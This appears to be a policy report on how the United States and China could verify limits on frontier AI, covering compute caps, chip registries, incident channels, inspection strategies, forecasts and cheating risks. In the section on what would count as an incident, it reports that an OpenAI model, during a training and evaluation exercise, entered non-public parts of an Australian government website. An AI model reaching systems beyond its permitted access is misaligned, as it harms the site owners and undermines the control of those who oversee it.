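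The slow connections would be enough for written answers but not for large-scale training. At one megabyte per second, a connection could carry about a million characters of text per second. Groups that train a model together, however, must keep exchanging updates to its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one full update is 200 gigabytes and would take more than two days to send. A large training run needs many thousands of updates. A group could train alone, but it would need 21 years to use one million chip-days. Developers are finding ways to exchange updates less often, which could make the limit less effective. The limit would also interfere with permitted work on images and video.

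As algorithms improve, the same amount of computing produces more capable AI each year, a problem that chip controls cannot solve. The superpowers could keep a 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests for years because a kiloton always measured the same explosive yield. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed compute limit could work indefinitely, and see verification as a way to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. Some researchers would restrict AI research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions. These have little in common with counting missiles and include whistleblowers, automated code reviews and sting operations.

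Companies own many of the sites that inspectors would need to visit. Verification at privately owned sites has some precedent. Soviet monitors worked outside a private rocket factory in Utah, and the IAEA inspects commercial nuclear plants. Baker notes that the nuclear powers volunteered their own commercial plants for inspection, which reassured other countries that their industries would not be at a disadvantage. But industry has also blocked verification. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information.

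Private ownership also makes it harder to assign blame. If a foreign customer rents 10,000 chips and carries out an undeclared run, the customer, the cloud company or the government may be responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations they could reasonably be expected to notice, so that failing to report one would count as evidence of complicity.

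## 2026: what governments and companies have agreed on AI

By the end of November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They had not announced any agreement to declare chips or training runs, or to let inspectors into data centres. Researchers had been designing verification methods since 2023, but there was still no US–China limit to check with them.

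### A dialogue that lapsed and restarted

American and Chinese officials first held a government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Geneva dialogue ended with the change of administration in Washington. A National Security Council director and an acting State Department envoy had led the American side, and the envoy's post ended too. By contrast, the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union created under their 1972 treaty, kept meeting under Nixon, Ford, Carter and Reagan.

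Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Officials had held a first round by 24 September, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Shortly before that, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security.

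Trump did not expect that week's summit in Washington to go further. "I want to leave it exactly where it is," he said of AI, adding that China took the same position (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

The White House published its account of the summit late on 25 September, and the Chinese government followed the next day. ChinaTechNews printed the two passages on AI together in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026):

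| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said both sides had agreed to use it, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but the Chinese government kept to "AI". The difference could matter because neither government published a definition, and most researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability. A government that wanted to keep an incident quiet could therefore argue that the model involved was not superintelligent.

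Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) also reports that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. It lists this separately from the AI channel, so it is unclear which of the two would carry a warning about a malfunctioning military AI system.

### What would count as an incident

Bessent described the channel as a direct way for either government to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly as of 17 November who would staff the channel, which incidents were serious enough to report, or what either side should do after an alert.

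In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for health insurance statistics. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records.

Suppose the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry. Its security staff would have seen an intrusion from an American company's computers. A warning would have helped only if OpenAI noticed what its model was doing and told Washington, an American official judged the incident serious enough to report, and someone in Beijing reached the people handling the intrusion before they treated it as an attack. Of these steps, the September agreement covers only the link between the two governments. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical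 event for an attack.

A warning can also give away too much. If Washington told Beijing that an American model had broken through a particular kind of defence, Beijing would learn what the model could do and which systems were vulnerable. This is a small version of the problem Coe and Vaynman model, in which the information that reassures a rival also helps it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

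The channel also gives neither side a way to find out what the other has left out. China would probably learn of an American model that attacked Chinese computers, even without a warning, but it would be much less likely to learn of a dangerous failure that stayed inside an American laboratory.

### Three accounts of one meeting

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Accounts differ on what they agreed about AI.

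Bessent gave the most specific version the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he said more narrowly that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover even a decision to move one supply truck, but the second would not cover a small attack.

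Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI. He added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation meant to control and suppress the technology.

*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. The account does not mention guardrails or an understanding on military decisions. Xi's general statement is compatible with what Bessent described but commits China to less. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that nine days after the meeting,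 neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

Even a clearly worded promise like this would be very hard to verify. Suppose software selects targets for a navy and an officer approves each one. If the officer has ten minutes to examine a target and often says no, a human is making the decision. If the software proposes 200 targets an hour, the officer has 18 seconds for each and may approve them all. A human is involved in both cases, and the missiles look the same from outside. Inspectors could check that the launch system required an officer's approval, but engineers could remove that requirement with a software update after the inspectors left. The inspectors would also need access to command systems, which armed forces guard closely. The promise resembles the SALT II ban on making the SS-16's third stage, which nobody could check.

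The September agreement had set the next exchange in the AI dialogue for November, but neither Bessent nor the Chinese account mentioned a session in Shenzhen. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Closer to the hotline than to the 1971 agreement

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, the political scientist Erica Lonergan (2026) argues that the September arrangements are confidence-building measures, not arms control. They would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and they include no verification or enforcement. She still thinks such measures could reduce the risk of accidental escalation. The two governments are competing hard over AI, but both worry about its role in decisions to use nuclear weapons.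 China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation.

Her classification fits the published terms, which set no limit that either side could break. The Shenzhen understanding is a partial exception, because it would restrict armed forces if the two governments wrote it down and defined it.

The closest US–Soviet precedents are the hotline of 1963 and the accidents agreement of 1971. The hotline gave the leaders a direct link but did not oblige them to report anything. The 1971 agreement required the two countries to warn each other and described what would trigger a warning. Based on what the governments have published, the AI channel is closer to the hotline. To match the 1971 agreement, the governments would have to list the incidents that require a warning.

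The superpowers took eight years to get from the hotline to a duty to warn, and another 16 to agree on permanent centres for sending such messages. Washington and Beijing could move faster, since they can copy the centres' staffing and standard message forms. Copying the independent check that radar provided on launch warnings would be harder, because many AI incidents leave no sign that another country can see.

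### Turning a promise into something checkable

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve Chinese, American and European authors. It draws on past cooperation to explore what the US and China could verify together and where the limits lie. Shih, Song and colleagues argue that verification could widen the range of AI risks on which the two countries can cooperate, because each would be more confident that the other was keeping its commitments.

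Much of their paper concerns how to turn a general goal into a concrete claim that someone can check. Trump's "minimum guardrails" show the need for this. One possible version would be: "Every model trained with more than a set amount of computation must pass an agreed test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks before release." To check that, the other side would need evidence that:

- the developer had declared all its large training runs
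- testers had run the agreed test properly
- the model the developer released was the one they had tested

Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Judging by these labels, oversight would rely mainly on people examining sites and records, proof on evidence that an outsider can check mathematically or by recomputation, and infrastructure on equipment in chips and data centres. The guardrail above could use all three. Auditors could watch the test. The developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested model for verifiers to compare with that of the released model. Network taps could help reveal undeclared runs in known data centres.

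They acknowledge that some of these mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing, and work with public authorities and industry. They also discuss how to do research that both sides can trust. The delay over the Votkinsk scanner and the joint cable tests of 1988 suggest starting this work early.

Joint research on AI verification faces an obstacle that the cable tests did not, because the United States is trying to keep its best chips away from China. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions, including on computing power that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese buyers were ordering few of them while China built up its own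 chip industry. Chinese and American researchers might therefore be able to test equipment together on H200s, but they would have to repeat much of the work on Chinese chips. A power reading that indicates training on one chip may indicate something else on another, just as the same seismic magnitude meant different yields in Nevada and at Semipalatinsk.

### What the companies have proposed

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing the development of automated AI, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Many of these would be verification tools. Asking for help developing them does not commit the companies to letting outsiders use them in their data centres.

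In September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, called for stricter regulation of advanced AI, as did Elon Musk. Amodei argued that this would require cooperation with China. The US and Chinese governments were both suspicious at first. Trump called the fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while the Chinese leadership and state-backed media accused Amodei of spreading fear to help the United States. Verification could show each government that the other was keeping to a limit, but not that the limit was fair, because even a pause that both sides fully observed would preserve the leader's advantage.

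A limit that stopped short of a pause would need a measure of how capable a model is. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*)

Here *N* is the number of words or word fragments in the test text, and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the one that came next. A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, while a better model that gives each a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. A limit on ability would therefore set a minimum perplexity.

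A limit based on perplexity could push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Such training can make a model much better at a task without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

If companies measured and published their own scores, they would be exchanging data voluntarily, without outside verification. To check the scores, verifiers would have to choose a text the company had not seen and run the model on it themselves. They would also need to know that the company had not submitted a version trained to predict text badly, and that it had no stronger model it hadn't declared. An undeclared model poses the same problem as the missiles in the warehouse. An agreement among American companies would leave out Chinese developers unless they chose to join.

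### Two test systems

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system to check AI computation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo says the system combines network taps with a technique called DiFR, which compares a model's outputs with those of a trusted reference copy. It gives three examples of claims that such technology might support: that chips are doing only inference, that a developer is running a particular model that has passed certain tests, and that training follows agreed code and data. A developer would let outsiders check one of these claims without revealing the model, its training data or customers' data.

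Amodo is also working on memory wipes, which would help show that an operator has not left a forbidden model on its chips. In one version, the verifier fills the memory with random data and asks for the data back. A server with eight H200s has about 1,128 gigabytes of chip memory. If it returns 1,100 gigabytes of random data correctly, and the data could not have been stored elsewhere, only 28 gigabytes are left for anything else. A model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, so the whole model cannot still be in memory. But the operator might have copied it to a disk or another machine first, so verifiers would also have to control the storage and the cables.

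The startup Lucid Computing is running a different kind of test on racks of older H100 chips in a research cluster. According to Amodo, a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring equipment and publishes the results, including failures. The team also has technical authority over the test plan, which should make the evidence more credible than a developer's own demonstration.

Amodo's account gives no results for either system. The most useful figures would be how often the equipment catches a hidden training run and how often it raises a false alarm. Suppose a data centre runs 500 jobs a day and the equipment wrongly flags 1% of them. Verifiers would have to investigate about five false alarms a day at that site, and the operator might have to reveal something about its work each time to clear itself. Results from a rack would also need confirming at a much larger scale, since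 a rack of this kind usually holds a few dozen chips and a large data centre holds tens of thousands.

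## Whether AI progress leaves time for gradual steps

Engineers may need years to extend AI monitoring equipment from a single rack to a whole data centre. The US–Soviet steps towards inspection took even longer. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the SALT I agreements in May 1972. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which provided for inspectors, 15.5 years later, and the more elaborate START I took effect 22.5 years after SALT I was signed. At the same pace, counting from their September 2026 summit, the United States and China would sign a treaty with inspectors in 2042 and bring a more elaborate one into force in 2049.

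### Two calendars

Shorter intervals from the history of inspection give very different dates:

| Interval | Length | Counted from 25 September 2026 |
|---|---:|---|
| SALT I signed to START I in force | 22.5 years | April 2049 |
| SALT I signed to INF Treaty signed | 15.5 years | April 2042 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention signed to first inspection | 4.4 years | February 2031 |
| US draft of the INF Treaty to first inspection | 16 months | January 2028 |
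| INF Treaty signed to first inspection | 207 days | April 2027 |

Verification needs less time than the two longest intervals suggest. For most of those years nobody was preparing inspections of missile bases, because the Soviet government would not have accepted them. Once both governments wanted a treaty, they went from an American draft to the first inspection in 16 months. But 16 months understates the time needed, since negotiators had been arguing over the same missiles since the early 1980s.

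September 2026 is also a generous starting point, because the summit's results were closer to the 1963 hotline than to SALT I. The superpowers took 24.5 years to get from the hotline to the INF Treaty. At that pace, a comparable AI agreement would arrive in 2051.

### Forecasts for the next two years

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to take over AI research long before most of these dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

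Lifland and colleagues' biggest piece of evidence is an estimate by METR, which measures AI abilities. METR thinks Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large effect by November 2026 at less than 4%. Their various methods now point to dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. However, much of the evidence concerns one company, and they have not worked out why their model was wrong.

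The group has also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, and they later raised that figure to about 75%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one member's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. A verification plan should therefore not depend on any one of these dates.

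OpenAI's target is slightly later. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a goal, not a forecast, but it falls only two months after the table's date for a repeat of the 16-month INF effort.

Chip production is growing quickly as well. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024. At that rate, it would grow by about 70% in 207 days, the time between the INF Treaty's signing and its first inspection. The INF Treaty, by contrast, banned both sides from building more of the types of missile that its inspectors counted.

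Growth on this scale would reduce old, undeclared chips' share of total computing power. If factories registered every new chip and total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, all the chips built before an agreement would provide about 16% of the total after two years. A hidden cluster with 1% of today's computing power would have 0.16% of the later total. But better algorithms would let it train more capable models, so it could become more dangerous even as its share shrank.

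### If institutions set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI's effects will arrive more slowly than its abilities, because the effects depend on how quickly people and organisations change. A hospital with a better diagnostic model, for example, still has to test it, train staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Kapoor and his colleagues call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence will follow. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

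If they are right, governments may have time to learn from declarations and incident reports before they need inspectors. Limits on training might also matter less than other measures, since Kapoor and his co-authors urge institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. But an inspectorate is an institution that takes time to build, so their argument also supports starting early.

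The two groups' disagreement depends partly on where the obstacles are. An AI company can use its own models for research without waiting for hospitals, regulators or customers, so organisational resistance should be weakest where Lifland and colleagues expect the fastest change. An agreement on training has to cover what happens inside those companies, so there may be less time for it than for an agreement on how armies or hospitals use AI.

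### Four ways to order the steps

Governments could arrange the same measures in at least four ways:

| Strategy | What it needs first | What it detects early | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the old order | Declarations and remote monitoring | Large undeclared data centres | AI advances before inspectors arrive |
| Run steps in parallel on a fixed schedule | One agreement that sets all the dates | Missing chips, then undeclared runs | Equipment is late or a government misses a date |
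| Prepare now for use after a crisis | Money, prototypes and trained staff | Nothing until governments activate it | The crisis comes too soon or produces no agreement |
| Begin with intrusive access | Leaders willing to open AI companies | Forbidden work at declared sites | A government refuses, secrets leak or work moves to hidden sites |

Following the US–Soviet sequence requires the least of governments at the start. They could begin with satellites and declarations, then add notifications and negotiate inspections some years later. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists what verifiers can already check or could check soon, including the amount of compute, its location and how operators divide it between training and inference. But if every step needs its own negotiation, each new administration has a chance to end the process, as happened to the dialogue that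 began in Geneva in 2024.

Declarations would be more useful if auditors checked them from the first day. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their compute and let outside auditors verify the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean 2026) gives an example in which a company uses 64% of its compute to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. Audited reports would combine data exchange with inspection, though at first within one country.

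The auditing would have to be thorough. In a fuller version of the same proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, under which companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported using 15% of its compute for this research might be using 21%.

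Preparing verification measures in parallel could save years. By Scher and Thiergart's upper estimates, engineers working on one measure at a time would need nine years, until 2035, to prepare a chip registry, visits to count chips, monitored exits, methods for recognising types of work and secure monitoring processors. If they started on all five at once, the last would be ready after three years, in 2029. The INF Treaty also used a parallel schedule, and a much faster one.

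Some verification equipment may be late, so an AI agreement would need substitutes. The monitors at Votkinsk used tape measures while they waited for their scanner. Similarly, if network taps were not ready by the agreed date, inspectors might get temporary access to a data centre's logs.

The think tank IFP proposes triggering changes when AI reaches set thresholds rather than on fixed dates. If automated AI research crossed a threshold that analysts had linked to severe risks, policymakers would encourage companies to move resources to other work. Such a rule would adapt to the speed of progress, but it would need a reliable way to tell when AI had crossed the threshold, and AI might cross it before the verification equipment was ready.

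Governments could also slow AI development while they built the equipment. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay a period of rapid AI progress driven by AI itself by about a year. They expect that delay to be insufficient on its own and would use it to set up a more durable system. An extra year would add substantially to the time available for a three-year schedule, but it would not be enough to make a nine-year sequence feasible.

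### Preparing for a crisis

Governments can develop equipment and train inspectors without China's agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions, and still finds that near-term research and policy can improve the prospects for later agreements. In a podcast interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project recommends building verification devices now, and kits for adding them to existing data centres.

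AI inspectors may be harder to recruit than missile treaty inspectors were. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 200 inspectors $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, far less than a large data centre costs, but an international organisation would have to abandon its usual pay scales.

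This strategy relies on a crisis to persuade governments to use what they have prepared. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) describes a hypothetical agreement reached after a "warning shot", an alarming but survivable AI incident. It also cites an October 2026 poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. Public support could help after an incident, but crises don't reliably lead to inspections. The Cuban missile crisis, for example, led to a hotline but not to inspections.

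A crisis might also come before the equipment is ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Similarly, the draft treaty clause *Article VII* requires operators to switch off chips if checks cannot show that the chips are free of prohibited work, and inspectors or other approved methods must confirm that they stay off. A switched-off chip is easy to verify, but the cost to businesses and customers would create strong pressure to switch it on again.

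Even a short preparation period could help. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that key measures, such as wiping chip memory every few minutes, might take about a year to implement. Any one of several such measures would probably make training with current algorithms infeasible. Developers might then need at least another year to find a way around them, although AI could shorten that time by speeding up their research.

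### Inspectors inside the companies

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes starting with "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could enter data centres, question staff and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything in the systems.

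AI companies already keep most of these records, so inspectors would need little new technology. Inspectors could also use the records to check rules that can't be checked with power meters, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work on research without a human. To find secret projects, Choussat and Khoja would compare chip producers' records with declared compute, then check satellite images and electricity use. This method works better for new chips than for chips that disappeared before anyone was counting them.

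Whole-lab inspection would be closer to the access that Iraq had to grant after its defeat than to US–Soviet arms inspection. Its proponents argue that if American and Russian inspectors could count each other's warheads, inspectors could also read work logs in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen. But Russian and American crews covered their warheads before inspectors counted them, and the monitors at the Votkinsk missile plant never went inside.

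### Inference before training

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* combines early, extensive access with a gradual return to training. In its recommended scenario, Plan A, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, make AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *Executive summary*, an outside account of the plan, each country would first declare its compute. The world would then pause new training runs, probably verifying the pause by checking that monitored chips were doing only inference. Training would resume after a long negotiation.

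Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says that auditors at data centres and chip factories would let each country confirm that at least 98.5% of the other's chips were at monitored sites. The remaining 1.5% could still matter, because in a country with two million AI chips it would be 30,000 chips, enough to provide one million chip-days of computing in just over a month.

Under a pause, checking inference is simpler because the permitted models do not change. Verifiers could use those models to recompute a random sample of outputs. If 1% of all outputs came from forbidden work that a permitted model could not reproduce, checking 300 would give a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. Like a missile ban, a pause is also easier to verify than a numerical limit, because any training run at a monitored site would be a violation.

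In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against putting all or most technical and political effort into inference-only verification. She does not call it useless or want researchers to move straight to training verification. She notes that checking that training stays within agreed limits is arguably harder but would allow some training to continue.

Her caution is sensible because inference-only checks can confirm only that no training is taking place. They would be of little use if Washington and Beijing would accept a cap on training but not a pause. Plan A also needs ways to verify training once the pause ends. Without them, governments would have to extend the pause or let training resume unchecked.

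Inference can also contribute to AI progress that an agreement forbids. An operator could use monitored chips to generate millions of practice solutions, smuggle them out and train another model on them at a small secret site. AI agents use inference to design better algorithms, so a data centre could pass an inference-only check while automating AI research. To stop this, governments would need rules about what the models were doing, and probably access to the companies' records.

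The 2029 date in Plan A may also be too late. If Lifland and colleagues' newer forecast is right, superhuman AI researchers will arrive about two years before the imagined deal. Several members of the project have already reconsidered the order. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say it may be better to start with domestic regulation and then expand it internationally. They argue this would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal.

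Domestic politics could delay either approach. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that a US president cannot simply impose reciprocal inspections. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and courts decide property and constitutional claims. These obstacles would be greater for whole-lab inspection. They are not always decisive. Under the INF Treaty, Soviet monitors reached a private plant in Utah within seven months of the signing, although they did not inspect the company's code.

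Another criticism, made in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, is that the plan has detailed arrangements for making compute visible but no procedures for deciding what to do when verifiers find something. If auditors found 5,000 unexplained chips, for example, the two governments would still need a way to decide whether this was a violation and how to respond.

### More evidence exposes more secrets

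Daley argues that improving one part of AI verification can make another part worse. Each additional check may expose valuable information, but protecting that information leaves more doubt about compliance. Better AI analysis raises the chance of catching a violation and also lets a rival infer more from the same evidence. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then use the remaining doubt to demand more checks.

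A record of chips' power use could reveal more as analysis software improves. When the agreement is signed, analysts might learn only whether the chips were training a model. Two years later, better software might extract the model's approximate size and how often the company's experiments failed from the same record. The inspected country could then stop sending new records, but the analysts would still have the old ones.

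Verifiers could reduce this danger by analysing the data inside the data centre, releasing only an agreed result and deleting the rest. But like the chemical inspectors' "blinded" instruments, an AI monitor limited to a fixed set of checks could miss anything new, such as an unfamiliar training method.

Choussat and Khoja reply that secrecy is already failing, because governments can bribe employees, hack companies or interfere with equipment. Lifland and colleagues also think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, inspections would reveal less new information. But inspectors with full access would still get complete and reliable information, rather than the fragments that spies get and can misinterpret.

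The threat of sabotage makes it harder to agree on inspections. Choussat and Khoja suggest that if a country refused access, a rival could still slow that country's AI development by attacking training runs or disrupting chip supplies. An inspector who had studied a data centre's equipment and security would know where such an attack would do the most damage. A government that expected sabotage would therefore have good reason to restrict access, as in Coe and Vaynman's model.

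### Why the leader might refuse

A government that expected to win the AI race would have little reason to accept even harmless checks. Daley considers a modest agreement under which both countries would declare large training runs in advance but could still carry them out. Both would benefit from the warnings if neither expected a small lead to last. But if a large lead could bring a decisive and lasting advantage, the leader would lose something by warning its rival.

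Suppose the leader values a lasting advantage at 100, an agreement at 40 and a race that produces no lasting advantage at 10. If *p* is the chance that its lead will last, racing is worth 100*p* + 10(1 − *p*). The leader prefers an agreement only if *p* is less than one third.

If the race also has a 20% chance of ending in a disaster worth −100, which the agreement would prevent, racing is worth 0.8[100*p* + 10(1 − *p*)] − 20. The leader then prefers an agreement as long as *p* is below about 72%. With these numbers, a shared danger makes agreement attractive even to a country that thinks its lead will probably last.

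The calculation depends on what political leaders believe, and verification cannot settle most of those beliefs. Inspectors can show that a rival is complying, but they cannot prove that a race would be disastrous. A leader who dismisses the danger would refuse an agreement under any of the four strategies. Preparing for a crisis at least allows for this, because the equipment would be ready if the leader changed their mind.

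### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. American courts would enforce the rules at home, they say, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own side ignored them. They consider meaningful verification almost impossible because the same model can write a legal brief, prepare a cyberattack or help design a protein without any visible change in inventory. They note that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section containing this argument.

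The difference between the two legal systems is a serious problem for some verification methods. An American employee who discovered a secret training run might be able to report it to a court, a journalist or Congress, while a Chinese employee would probably face greater danger and have fewer ways to report it. Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes would therefore give Washington less assurance about China than they would give Beijing about the United States.

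But the expectation of cheating is a reason to use checks that don't depend on Chinese courts or on trust. Counting chips can help verify a limit on chips or training, though Dodge and Hochberg are right that it cannot show what a model is for. Inspectors could test some claims about how the chips were used by rerunning computations. Dodge and Hochberg's claim that arms control treaties limited what the United States could learn about the regulated weapons fits poorly with New START, because Washington lost information about Russian forces when the inspections and data exchanges stopped.

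They would deny China chips, manufacturing tools and talent, and speed up American and allied development. Denial, like an agreement, requires enforcement, and they give examples of enforcement failing. Singapore charged three men over servers said to contain restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Better chip tracking would therefore help with both denial and an agreement.

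Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control over key technologies will halve in five to ten years. The United States could use its advantage to delay China, or it could offer to relax some restrictions in return for inspections. If the estimates are right, its bargaining position would weaken while it waited. Denying China these technologies could also give it a reason to build its own chips, which outsiders would find harder to track.

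### When a weak first step becomes the last

Weak measures may also reduce the pressure for stronger ones. Westover (2026) makes this argument in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* about requiring companies to convince auditors that a model is safe before releasing it. Since nobody yet knows how to show this for a sufficiently dangerous model, Westover expects the auditors' judgments to be controversial and companies to continue dangerous work with a "stamp of approval". International agreements could have the same problem if politicians presented a dialogue or an unaudited declaration as proof that AI was under control.

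The Limited Test Ban Treaty gives some support to this worry, since the complete ban its negotiators hoped would follow has never taken effect. But Khrushchev had already refused inspections, so demanding them might have produced no treaty.

Negotiators could reduce the risk by agreeing on the next steps in advance. A first AI agreement could, for example, expire after 18 months unless auditors had started checking the declarations. The expiry date would put pressure on a stalling government, but it could also end a useful exchange because a piece of equipment was late. The agreement would therefore have to distinguish technical delays from refusals.

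### Inspections that start automatically

A government may have inspection rights and still hesitate to use them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a global network that would monitor power-grid data, chip exports, cloud use patterns and information that operators volunteer. Unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. They leave open how sensitive the triggers should be.

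Triggering inspections automatically would solve a problem with the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members have never requested a challenge inspection. An alarm from shared sensors would start an inspection without revealing a spy or looking like a diplomatic attack. Automatic triggers could also save time, which matters because an operator can erase evidence of a computation much faster than a country can dismantle a missile factory.

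Too many false alarms could overwhelm the inspectors. If the network checked 1,000 data centres every day and wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would produce ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. That is more than the roughly 3,000 verification activities the IAEA carries out annually at over 1,300 facilities. Requiring two independent warning signs, each with a 1% error rate, would cut the false alarms to about 37 a year. But if each sign appeared in 80% of real violations, both would appear in only 64%, so inspectors would miss more cheating.

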